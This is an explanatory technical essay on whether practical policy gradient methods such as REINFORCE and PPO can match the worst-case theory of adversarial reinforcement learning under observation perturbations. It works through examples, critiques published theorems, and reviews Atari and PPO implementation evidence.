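# Can robustness analyses of practical policy gradient methods match the worst-case theory of adversarial reinforcement learning?

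## Policy gradients, adversaries and worst-case return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Policy gradient methods, one of its main families of algorithms, adjust the parameters of an explicit rule for acting, called the policy, in the direction that raises expected reward. A policy learned this way can perform well normally but fail because of a small error in what the agent observes. Adversarial reinforcement learning studies the worst such disturbance and the policies that would withstand it. Much of its theory concerns idealised learners, and the algorithms used in practice differ from these in ways that may or may not matter.

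### The decision process

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines a finite Markov decision process by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model $P(s'|s,a)$ giving the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The discount factor reduces the weight of a reward $t$ steps ahead to $\gamma^t$.

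A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value at a state is the expected discounted reward from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi,\ s_0=s\Big].$$

With rewards of at most 1, the value cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, measures how much better that first action is than the policy's average behaviour. If a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions with Q-values 3 and 1, the value of the state is 2 and the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$.

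Two further facts about these processes matter later. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some single policy has the highest value from every state at once; it goes by the name of the Bellman optimal policy. And each policy has a discounted state visitation distribution,

$$d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)=(1-\gamma)\big(p_0(s)+\gamma\,p_1(s)+\gamma^2p_2(s)+\dots\big),$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the probability that the agent, having started from $s_0$ and followed the policy, is in state $s$ after $k$ steps. It is roughly the share of its discounted time that the agent spends in $s$. A policy gradient method learns mostly about the states to which this distribution gives weight.

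### REINFORCE and PPO

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy, in practice usually the weights of a neural network. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave such a policy a function approximator of its own, separate from any estimate of value, and updated it along the gradient of expected reward. The policy gradient theorem provides that gradient:

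$$(1-\gamma)\,\nabla_{\theta}V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)=\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi_\theta}_{s_0}(s)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)\,g_\theta(s,a)\,Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a).$$

Here $g_\theta(s,a)$ denotes $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$, the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The theorem weights each direction by the action's value $Q$, then averages over the actions the policy takes and the states it visits. The expression contains no derivative of the visitation distribution, so an agent can estimate it from its own experience. Replacing $Q$ with the advantage leaves the gradient unchanged, provided the parameterisation keeps the action probabilities in each state summing to one.

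REINFORCE is the oldest algorithm of this kind. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that its weight changes lie along the gradient of expected reinforcement. In the notation above, with step size $\eta_t$, the expected update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_{\theta_t}(s,a)\,Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big],$$

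where the states follow the visitation distribution of the current policy $\pi_t$ and the actions follow $\pi_t$ itself. An implementation has no access to the expectation or to $Q$. It runs the policy for some episodes and puts the returns it happened to observe in their place.

Taking one gradient step per batch of experience is wasteful, but taking many steps on the same batch often, in the experience of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, produces destructively large changes of policy. Their remedy, PPO, starts from the ratio between the new and the old probability of an action, $r_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t|s_t)$, and maximises

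$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ c_t\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of the advantage and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the batch. The clipped ratio $c_t$ equals $r_t$ when $r_t$ is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. They suggest setting the clip range $\epsilon$ to 0.2.

Suppose the ratio for some action has risen to 1.4, so the new policy takes it 40% more often than the old one did. If the advantage is $+1$, the unclipped term is 1.4 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so this sample no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage is $-1$, the two terms are $-1.4$ and $-1.2$. The minimum is $-1.4$, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the ratio back down. Clipping therefore removes the gradient that would move the policy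 further in a direction that appears beneficial, but keeps the gradient that would undo a mistake. The ratio can still leave the clipping range, because other samples also update the shared parameters.

The full objective subtracts a squared-error term, which trains the value estimate when the policy and value function share a network, and may add an entropy bonus $c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](s_t)$ to keep the policy exploring. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. For two actions, it ranges from 0, when one is certain, to $\ln 2\approx0.69$, when they are equally likely. Each iteration collects a fixed number of time steps from several parallel copies of the agent, estimates advantages using a learned value function, and makes several passes over the data, usually with the Adam optimiser.

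Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with a clip range of 0.2 and $-0.39$ with neither clipping nor a penalty on large policy changes. The policies drew continuous actions from a Gaussian distribution, and training used no entropy bonus.

### Three places for an adversary

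An adversary can interfere with the learning itself. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary that can adapt to what the learner does and arbitrarily change rewards and transitions at every step, in up to a fixed fraction of the training episodes. The learner must then find as good a policy as it can from the partly corrupted data.

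Another type of adversary controls the dynamics. The agent observes the true state, but the environment may follow any transition model in a permitted set, called the uncertainty set, and the guarantee must hold for the worst of them. Policy gradient work on this problem is fairly recent. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) motivates it by the mismatch between the environment where an agent trains and the one where it later acts. A typical case is a robot whose limbs are heavier than they were in the simulator.

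Third, an opponent may alter only what the agent observes, which is the main concern of the worst-case theory discussed here. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings. A wrong reading does not move the car, but a policy that treats the reading as correct may steer it into a wall. Standard models of partial observation do not cover this case because they fix the probability of each observation in advance, whereas an adversary picks the permitted error that most harms the agent's policy.

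### The strongest observation adversary

An observation adversary is a map $\nu$ from each state $s$ to an observation $\nu(s)$ in a permitted set $B(s)$, typically all states within a small distance of $s$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s$. Without the restriction to $B(s)$, the adversary could show the agent anything, and the problem can become trivial.

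Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary is deterministic, does not change over time and reacts only to the current state. Many known attacks meet these assumptions because they compute a perturbation from the current input and a network with fixed weights. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) lets the adversary randomize its choice of observation, but this gives it no extra power because some deterministic adversary is already optimal.

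For a given policy, the strongest adversary $\nu^*(\pi)$ is the permitted one that makes the policy's value lowest. One adversary achieves this at all states simultaneously, and the resulting value satisfies

$$V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)=\min_{s_\nu\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a|s_\nu)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s')\big],$$

where $\pi\circ\nu$ denotes the policy acting on falsified observations and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for the transition. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess converges to the answer. That settles how to evaluate one fixed policy. It leaves open whether some policy is best against its own strongest adversary from every state, as the Bellman optimal policy is when there is no adversary.

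The natural return of a policy is its expected return with no adversary present, and its worst-case return is its expected return against $\nu^*(\pi)$. The gap between them can be as large as the rewards allow. For example, suppose a process has two states, left and right, and an action earns 1 if it matches the state and 0 otherwise. A fair coin decides the next state whatever the agent does. With $\gamma=0.9$, the policy that always matches has a natural return of 10, but an adversary that can swap the two observations reduces this to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and acts uniformly at random has an expected return of 5 with or without the adversary.

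In a problem with millions of possible observations, nobody can compute the minimum return exactly, so experimenters run several attacks and report the lowest return they find. Apart from sampling noise, this can only overstate the true worst-case return, sometimes by a lot. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained a policy without an adversary on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its natural return was 3081. The return fell to 2923 under random noise on the observations, 1763 under an attack that tries to change the chosen action as much as possible, and 79 under an attacker that was itself trained by reinforcement learning. Without the last one or two attacks, the policy would have looked fairly robust.

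### What would count as a match

Ordinary policy gradient methods aim for the policy with the highest natural return, so they could match worst-case theory if that policy also had the highest worst-case return. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is true for a restricted class of observation adversaries. Results of this kind establish which policy is best but do not analyze any algorithm.

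A stronger requirement is to match the theory's convergence guarantee, so that the algorithm as people run it provably reaches the policy the theory recommends. Gradient methods do not automatically meet this requirement, because expected return is not a concave function of the policy's parameters and gradient ascent may stop at a suboptimal policy. Usually one can prove convergence only to a first-order stationary policy, where the gradient is zero. Such a policy is guaranteed to be the best one only if gradient domination holds, meaning that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy.

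Engineers will care most about a third kind of match, which is whether the measured worst-case return, meaning what trained agents earn under the strongest available attacks, is close to what the theory predicts. None of these three kinds of match implies the next. The Hopper policy above shows this. The *Tension* paper of Li and colleagues works in a setting where one policy is best for both natural and worst-case return, yet ordinary training still produced a policy that an attacker could nearly disable.

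### The idealised updates

To connect REINFORCE and PPO with worst-case theory, analysts first rewrite them as attempts to imitate a better policy. They measure how far apart two policies are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, which is the average, under $p$, of the log-ratio between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to an action. For $p=(0.75,0.25)$ and $q=(0.5,0.5)$, it is about 0.13, and swapping $p$ and $q$ changes it to about 0.14.

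Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, split each update into two operations. An improvement step constructs a target policy with a higher return than the current one, and a projection step looks for the closest policy that the parameters can express. For REINFORCE the target is

$$\varphi_t(a|s)=\frac{Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\,\pi_t(a|s)}{V^{\pi_t}(s)}.$$

In the coin-tossing example, with Q-values 3 and 1, the target policy $\varphi_t$ takes the better action with probability 0.75. The gradient of $\text{KL}(\varphi_t\|\pi_\theta)$ at a state is $-\sum_a\varphi_t(a|s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$. Weighting this gradient by $d^{\pi_t}(s)V^{\pi_t}(s)$ and summing over states cancels the factor $V^{\pi_t}$ and leaves the REINFORCE gradient with its sign reversed. One REINFORCE step therefore moves the policy towards the target without fully projecting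 onto it.

For PPO with an entropy bonus of weight $1/\beta$, the target is proportional to $\exp(\beta A^{\pi_t}(s,a))$. With $\beta=1$, this target gives the better action a probability of 0.88. The KL divergence is taken in the opposite direction, from the learned policy to the target, which favours policies that concentrate their probability on the target's most likely action. Ghosh and colleagues attribute PPO's need for clipping to this.

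The measurement-error paper by Li and colleagues adopts both constructions and examines how robustness is affected if the policy ends up close to its target but not exactly on it. In their account, PPO targets the average error, which weights each state's distance from the target by how often the agent visits that state, but robustness requires a small maximum error, which is the distance at the worst state.

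The analysis assumes a finite set of actions and a closed and bounded set of states. It also assumes that $Q^{\pi_t}$ and $A^{\pi_t}$ are exact and that updates use true expectations over the visitation distribution instead of samples. For REINFORCE, all Q-values must be positive. If returns are bounded below, adding a constant ensures this, though the shift may slow convergence. The explicit formula for the PPO update omits the clipping operator. The convergence rates that Agarwal and colleagues prove for small problems also assume exact gradients, as well as a separate parameter for every state-action pair. The claim of Li and colleagues about maximum error concerns a target policy whose most likely action in every state is already the Bellman optimal policy's action.

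## When one policy is best against every observation error

The Bellman optimal policy is a sensible target for robust training only if it is also the best policy under attack. An optimal robust policy is one whose worst-case return from every state is at least as high as that of any other policy. Such a policy always exists when there is no adversary, but Zhang and colleagues proved that it may not exist when an adversary perturbs the observations. A problem with a single decision is enough to show why.

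### Two states that the adversary can swap

In a one-step version of the earlier left-and-right example, with the states renamed 1 and 2, the agent still earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise, and the adversary may still swap the observations. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes action 1 when it sees state 1, and $q$ the probability that it does so when it sees state 2. In state 1, the adversary shows whichever observation makes action 1 less likely, so the worst-case return is $\min(p,q)$. In state 2, the worst-case return is $1-\max(p,q)$.

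In the worst case, the policy "always action 1" earns 1 from state 1 and 0 from state 2, and "always action 2" does the reverse. An optimal robust policy would have to earn 1 from both states. No policy can do this, because any policy's worst-case returns from the two states add up to $1-|p-q|$, which is at most 1. The Bellman optimal policy, with $p=1$ and $q=0$, earns 0 from both states in the worst case.

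Zhang and colleagues use a longer process with three states, a discount factor of 0.99 and an adversary that can make any state look like any other to the agent. Action 1 keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 1 in the second and third states. Action 2 moves the agent to the next state in a cycle and gives a reward of 1 only when it leaves the first state. With no adversary, the best policy leaves the first state and then stays put, for a return of 100 from any starting state. The worst-case returns are as follows.

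| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Each action with probability ½ | 50 | 50 | 50 |

To match the best return from states 2 and 3, a policy must take action 1 whatever it observes. Its return from state 1 is then 0, while the coin-flipping policy's is 50, so no policy is best from all three states. Randomising can also be necessary. Every deterministic policy that the table omits falls to 0 from every state, so no deterministic policy does at least as well as coin-flipping from all three. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any given randomised one from every state.

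In this process, an agent that takes the wrong action once and then returns to the optimal policy gets 99 instead of 100. The adversary does its damage by causing the same small mistake at every step.

The non-existence result depends on requiring one policy to be best from every state at once. A policy gradient method instead maximises the expected return from a given distribution of starting states. In a finite problem, the worst-case expected return is a continuous function of the action probabilities, so some policy maximises it. In the one-decision example, if the agent starts in state 1 with probability 0.6, "always action 1" is best and earns 0.6. If the probability is 0.4, "always action 2" is best. The best policy therefore depends on where the agent is likely to start, whereas the Bellman optimal policy does not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the classic definition of optimality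 probably does not suit this problem, and suggest looking at other definitions or at policies that remember past observations.

### An adversary that cannot change the optimal action

In both examples, the adversary does harm by confusing states that need different actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that this kind of confusion is rare in practice. Write $Q^*$ for the Q-function of the Bellman optimal policy, and $M(s)$ for the set of actions with the highest $Q^*$ at state $s$. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state as the permitted observations with the same optimal action:

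$$B^*(s)=\{\,o\in B(s)\ :\ M(o)=M(s)\,\}.$$

Their 2024 paper assumes that $B^*(s)=B(s)$ for every state, where $B(s)$ contains all states within distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. This assumption is much stronger than it appears. It means that the optimal action stays the same over any step no longer than $\epsilon$. If the state space is connected, such steps link any two states, so the same action is optimal everywhere and the agent could act optimally without observing the state.

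The later measurement-error paper by Li and colleagues avoids this consequence by changing the problem rather than adding an assumption. In their intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP), the adversary must choose its observation from $B^*(s)$. Near a boundary between two optimal actions, the adversary can still falsify the observation, but the false observation must be on the same side of the boundary as the true state.

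They prove that in this restricted problem the Bellman optimal policy is an optimal robust policy. A short argument gives the same result. Whatever the adversary does, an agent that acts on false observations is still following some policy in the original process, and no policy there earns more than the Bellman optimal value, so that value is an upper bound on every worst-case return. The Bellman optimal policy attains this bound because, whichever permitted observation it receives, it takes an action that is optimal at the true state.

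This argument does not require finitely many actions or a continuous $Q^*$. Li and colleagues need those properties for their separate claim that the restriction excludes very little.

In the one-decision example, the two states have different optimal actions, so each intrinsic neighbourhood contains only the true state and the adversary can do nothing. In the three-state process, states 2 and 3 share an optimal action, so the adversary may still swap them, but this has no effect on the Bellman optimal policy. It may no longer swap either of them with state 1, and only those swaps did harm.

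### The operator behind the theorem

Li and colleagues prove the theorem by another route. Their consistent adversarial robust (CAR) operator turns one estimate of the Q-function into another:

$$(\mathcal{T}_{car}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{s'_\nu\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'}Q(s'_\nu,a')\big)\Big].$$

The agent sees the false observation $s'_\nu$ and picks the action that looks best there. The outer $Q$ gives the value of that action at the true next state $s'$, and the adversary chooses the observation that minimizes this value. The ordinary Bellman operator uses $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ instead of this minimum. In the restricted problem, the two operators agree at $Q^*$, so $Q^*$ is a fixed point of both.

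The ordinary operator is a contraction: it brings any two Q-functions closer together by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so repeating it leads to $Q^*$ from any starting point. The CAR operator is not a contraction. Suppose two actions have values 2 and 1 at the true next state, and 0.02 and 0.01 at an observation the adversary may show. The first action looks best at both, so the bracket equals 2. If the two small values are swapped, the Q-function changes by only 0.01, but the adversary can now make the agent choose the second action, and the bracket falls to 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the operator has turned a difference of 0.01 into a difference of 0.9.

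The counterexample in the appendix of Li and colleagues works in the same way, but the printed version has a small error. It puts the true state at $-\epsilon/2$, where the adversary can cause the second action under both Q-functions, so the example does not distinguish them. Moving the state to $-3\epsilon/4$ repairs the proof.

A weaker form of convergence holds for smooth environments. Within the ISA-MDP, repeatedly applying the operator brings the estimate to within $2\gamma\epsilon L/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^*$, where $L$ measures how quickly rewards and transition probabilities change with the state. At $\gamma=0.99$ this bound is $198\,\epsilon L$, so the guarantee is useful only if $\epsilon L$ is very small.

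### How many states the restriction affects

The theorem matters for the original adversary only if $B^*(s)$ and $B(s)$ are the same at nearly all states. Li and colleagues call the difference between the two problems negligible in complex environments and think the ISA-MDP applies wherever the unrestricted problem does.

They support this with a theorem about where the two neighbourhoods differ. According to the theorem, every affected state lies within $\epsilon$ of a tie, where two actions share the highest value, or of a point where $Q^*$ jumps and the optimal action changes. This is correct when there are finitely many actions. They also say that the affected set has a volume of about $O(\epsilon^d)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state. That volume would be almost zero for small errors and many dimensions.

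The theorem does not imply this rate, and the rate is wrong in most problems. An elementary argument shows why, though neither paper by Li and colleagues contains it. Suppose $Q^*$ is continuous, action 1 is the only optimal action in one region, and action 2 is the only one in another. By continuity, the optimal action can change only at a tie, so every path between the regions crosses a tie. The ties therefore separate the regions, and in general they form a set of dimension $d-1$, such as a curve in a plane or a surface in three dimensions. The states within $\epsilon$ of this set form a layer about $2\epsilon$ thick, so the affected volume shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, whatever the dimension.

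The appendix to the measurement-error paper proves the $\epsilon^d$ bound only for a continuous $Q^*$ with a finite number of ties. In one dimension, a single tie can separate two regions with different optimal actions. The paper's example, on the interval from $-1$ to 1, has one tie at 0 and an affected set of length $2\epsilon$, which fits either rate because $d=1$. In two or more dimensions, a path can go around any finite number of points. If the state space is a square or a cube, finitely many ties therefore imply that one action is optimal everywhere, so the proved bound covers only problems in which the agent doesn't need observations.

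Suppose the states form a unit square, with one action optimal to the left of $x=0.5$ and another to the right. Observation errors of up to 0.05 affect every state with $x$ between 0.45 and 0.55, a strip covering 10% of the square. If the actions tied only at one isolated point, the errors would affect a disc of radius 0.05, less than 1% of the square. Halving the maximum error reduces the strip to 5% of the square and the disc to a quarter of its area.

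More dimensions can make the problem worse, because an adversary's small changes to every coordinate can add up. For example, suppose states are spread evenly over a 17-dimensional unit cube, and the optimal action depends on whether the coordinates sum to more than 8.5. Errors of 0.05 per coordinate can shift the sum by 0.85. The sum has a standard deviation of about 1.19, so roughly half of all states are close enough to the boundary for the adversary to change which action appears optimal. Under the $\epsilon^d$ rate for a single tie, the share would be around $10^{-17}$.

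The share depends on how large the errors are compared with the spread of the states. If the 17 coordinates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same errors affect about 16% of states, or 4% if the boundary depends on only one of those coordinates.

The volume of the affected states is a poor guide to the harm an adversary can do, because an agent visits some states more often than others. For example, a controller that balances a pole by pushing left or right keeps the pole close to upright, where the better push changes from one direction to the other. The agent may therefore spend most of its time in the affected states even if they make up a small part of the state space.

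Jumps in $Q^*$ raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that in many tasks with sparse rewards the jumps form a set of zero volume. However, the layer of states around that set has positive volume. Jumps are also more dangerous than ties. Near a tie in a continuous $Q^*$, the two actions have almost equal values, so confusing them once reduces the return only slightly. Near a jump, such as the edge of a cliff, one wrong action may lose a large part of the return.

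### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, as robot torques and forces usually are, the restriction can exclude every false observation. Suppose the state $s$ is a number and the agent makes a single decision, choosing any number $a$ for a reward of $-(s+a)^2$. The best action, $a=-s$, is different in every state, so each state's intrinsic neighbourhood contains only that state. The theorem still holds, but it covers only an adversary that leaves the observation unchanged.

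The theorem about ties and jumps fails in this example. There are no ties, because each state has exactly one optimal action, and no jumps, because the reward is continuous. The theorem would therefore imply that no state is affected, but every state is. Its proof starts from a state with a unique optimal action and finds, for each other action, a distance within which that action remains inferior. It then takes the smallest of these distances, which is positive when there are finitely many actions, but with a continuum of actions the distances can come arbitrarily close to zero.

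The Bellman optimal policy is still a reasonable choice in the example. If the adversary shows $s+\epsilon$, the agent takes action $-s-\epsilon$ and loses $\epsilon^2$, so it loses only 0.01 when the error is 0.1.

The Bellman optimal policy is still not an optimal robust policy against an adversary with errors of up to $\epsilon$, because it loses $\epsilon^2$ from state 3, where always taking action $-3$ loses nothing. But no policy can keep its loss below $\epsilon^2$ from every state. When the agent sees $o$, the true state may be $o-\epsilon$ or $o+\epsilon$, and any action is at least $\epsilon$ away from the right one for at least one of these states. Randomising does not help, because it only adds variance to a squared loss. The Bellman optimal policy therefore has the smallest possible loss from its worst starting state.

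### What an approximate theorem would need

For continuous actions, the useful question is how much value the agent loses when an observation error changes its action slightly. Suppose that for every action, $Q^*$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. If the adversary shows $s'$ instead of $s$, the agent takes the action that is best at $s'$. Between the two states, the value of each action changes by at most $L\epsilon$, so this action is at most $2L\epsilon$ worse than the best action at $s$. Adding up the discounted losses gives

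$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi^*\circ\nu}(s)\le\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V^*$ is the Bellman optimal value and $\pi^*$ the Bellman optimal policy. No policy has a worst-case return above $V^*(s)$. The Bellman optimal policy is therefore within this distance of the best possible worst-case return from every state, with finitely many actions or infinitely many. The bound also covers the layer of states around a tie, with no need to exclude it.

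Li and colleagues do not state this result, but their lemmas give a value for $L$. They call an environment smooth if, per unit of distance between two states, the reward changes by at most $L_r$ and the next-state probabilities change by at most $L_{\mathbb{P}}$. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, these conditions give $L=L_r+\gamma L_{\mathbb{P}}/(1-\gamma)$.

The resulting guarantee can be weak. If $L_r$ and $L_{\mathbb{P}}$ are both 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, then $L=10$ and the bound on the loss is $200\epsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return is at most 10, so the bound is informative only for errors below 0.05. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is informative only for errors below 0.005. In the quadratic example, the loss grows with $\epsilon^2$ because the reward is flat around the optimal action. A sharper theorem would have to use this kind of curvature.

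The smoothness condition is poorly suited to robots because it compares the probabilities of each possible next state. In a deterministic simulator, two nearby states usually lead to two different next states with certainty, so the distance between the two distributions is as large as it can be, however close together the next states are. A more suitable condition would limit how far apart the next states can be. If an action never multiplies the distance between two states by more than a factor $K$, and $\gamma K<1$, then $L=L_r/(1-\gamma K)$ suffices. A legged robot about to fall may well violate even this condition, because small differences in posture grow quickly.

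Another possible starting point is a bound from Zhang and colleagues that applies to any policy, optimal or not. It limits the loss under the strongest adversary by

$$\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the policy acts identically at the true and false observations and 1 if the actions it might take at one do not overlap with those it might take at the other. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if an observation error produces a $D_{TV}$ below about 0.005.

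For the deterministic policy $a=-s$, the total variation distance is 1 for any nonzero error, because the distributions of two different deterministic actions do not overlap, however close the actions are. The bound is therefore useless, even though the actual loss is $\epsilon^2$. An approximate theorem for continuous control would have to measure the difference between two actions by its effect on value.

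Even then, the theorem would apply to the exact Bellman optimal policy. Training only approximates that policy, so a guarantee for a trained agent would also have to bound its maximum error, since an agent with a small average error can still be dangerously wrong in some states.

### The evidence from Atari games

Li and colleagues also support their assumption with experiments on Atari games, where the agent sees the screen and chooses from a short list of joystick moves. They show frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner next to adversarial versions of the same frames. The ball, cars and trucks have the same positions and directions in both versions, so a person would make the same move. These examples illustrate the assumption but do not measure how often it holds.

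The stronger evidence comes from agents that keep their score under attack. CAR-DQN learns a Q-function and acts on it, so it is not a policy gradient method. It approximately minimises the largest Bellman error, which is the gap between the Q-function and the result of applying the Bellman operator to it. Despite the method's name, this is the ordinary Bellman operator, not the CAR operator. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range, the largest change used in training. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes ten gradient steps towards a perturbation that makes the agent's preferred action less likely.

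The best-performing version of CAR-DQN scored 21.0 in Pong, the maximum, with or without the attack. In BankHeist it scored 1349.6 without the attack and 1347.6 with it. In RoadRunner it scored 49,398 without the attack and 49,456 with it, while a standard agent's score fell from 41,492 to 0. A second attack reduced CAR-DQN's RoadRunner score to 47,526.

These results are good evidence that an agent can achieve high natural return and also resist such small errors in these games. The standard agent must then have collapsed because of its training, not because the two aims conflict. Even for Atari, the evidence is limited, since the strongest adversary might do more damage than either attack. With pixel changes of up to 5/255, the RoadRunner score under PGD fell to 15,592. This may be because the larger changes make some situations truly ambiguous, or only because the agent never trained on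 changes that large.

The results are weak evidence about continuous control. A game screen is redundant, because many pixels show the position of the ball and changing each by a few grey levels leaves the ball clearly visible. The altered frame is usually not one that the game would draw, so it does not represent a different situation with a different best move. A robot may have only one number for the angle of a joint. Changing that number gives a reading that would be correct for another posture, where the best torque is different. Small errors can leave the best action unchanged when the policy chooses among a few joystick moves, but they generally change the best torque at least a little when torques are continuous.

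The *Tension* paper by Li and colleagues nevertheless applies the ISA-MDP to simulated robots with continuous actions and describes robustness and optimality as aligned in principle in most practical tasks. Its experiments limit attackers by the size of the observation error. Limiting them to the intrinsic neighbourhood would require knowing $Q^*$, and for a robot whose best torque changes with every posture, that neighbourhood would allow no error at all.

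## What convergence proofs cover in PPO as it is coded

The Bellman optimal policy resists small observation errors, but this helps only if training gets close to that policy. The idealised PPO update, which moves the policy towards a better target using exact advantages, omits most of what PPO implementations contain. Three analyses from 2026 include some of the omitted parts and prove convergence or sample bounds for the resulting algorithms. All three study training without an adversary.

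### What the code adds

PPO code estimates advantages from sampled experience with the help of a critic, a learned function $V_w(s)$ that predicts the value of each state. The usual recipe is generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{\ell\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^{\ell}\,\hat\delta_{t+\ell},\qquad \hat\delta_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V_w(s_{t+1})-V_w(s_t).$$

At $\lambda=0$, the estimate uses one observed reward and the critic's prediction for the next state. At $\lambda=1$, the predictions for intermediate states cancel, leaving the observed rewards and the prediction for the current state. Values in between balance the critic's errors against the noise in the rewards.

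The code then makes several passes, called epochs, over the same batch, using small random portions called minibatches. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that gathered the data. PPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities partly corrects for this, and clipping limits the correction.

Most implementations also normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this because it stabilises the scale of the gradient, but subtracting the mean can also change an advantage's sign. Estimates of 1, 2 and 3 become $-1.22$, 0 and 1.22, so an action that looked better than the policy's average now has a negative advantage. The effect of subtracting the mean cancels on average in an unclipped gradient at the first step, but not under clipping, which treats positive and negative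 advantages differently.

The Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient and adds momentum, so the parameters do not move along the estimated gradient. Observation scaling subtracts a running mean from each coordinate of the state and divides the result by a running standard deviation. When these statistics change, so does the policy as a function of the raw state, even without a gradient step. Scaling also affects the size of an attack. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the raw reading reaches the network as an error of 0.5.

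Simulators usually stop an episode at a time limit, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks the handling of this cut-off as the most consequential implementation detail. A robot that is still walking at the limit would have kept earning reward, so the code should use the critic's estimate of future reward from the last state. Code that treats the cut-off like a fall uses zero instead, although the correct value is about 100 with a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$. The survey also cites a list of 37 smaller details that Shengyi Huang and others compiled in 2022.

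### Early studies of the code

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older method that explicitly limits the KL divergence between successive policies. They found that most of PPO's advantage in reward came from details that appeared only in the code or were described as auxiliary. According to the survey, PPO performed equally well in their tests without clipping, and TRPO matched PPO once it had the same implementation details. The survey also cites Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), who trained 250,000 agents and traced most of the variation in performance to observation normalisation, the initial network weights and the learning-rate schedule.

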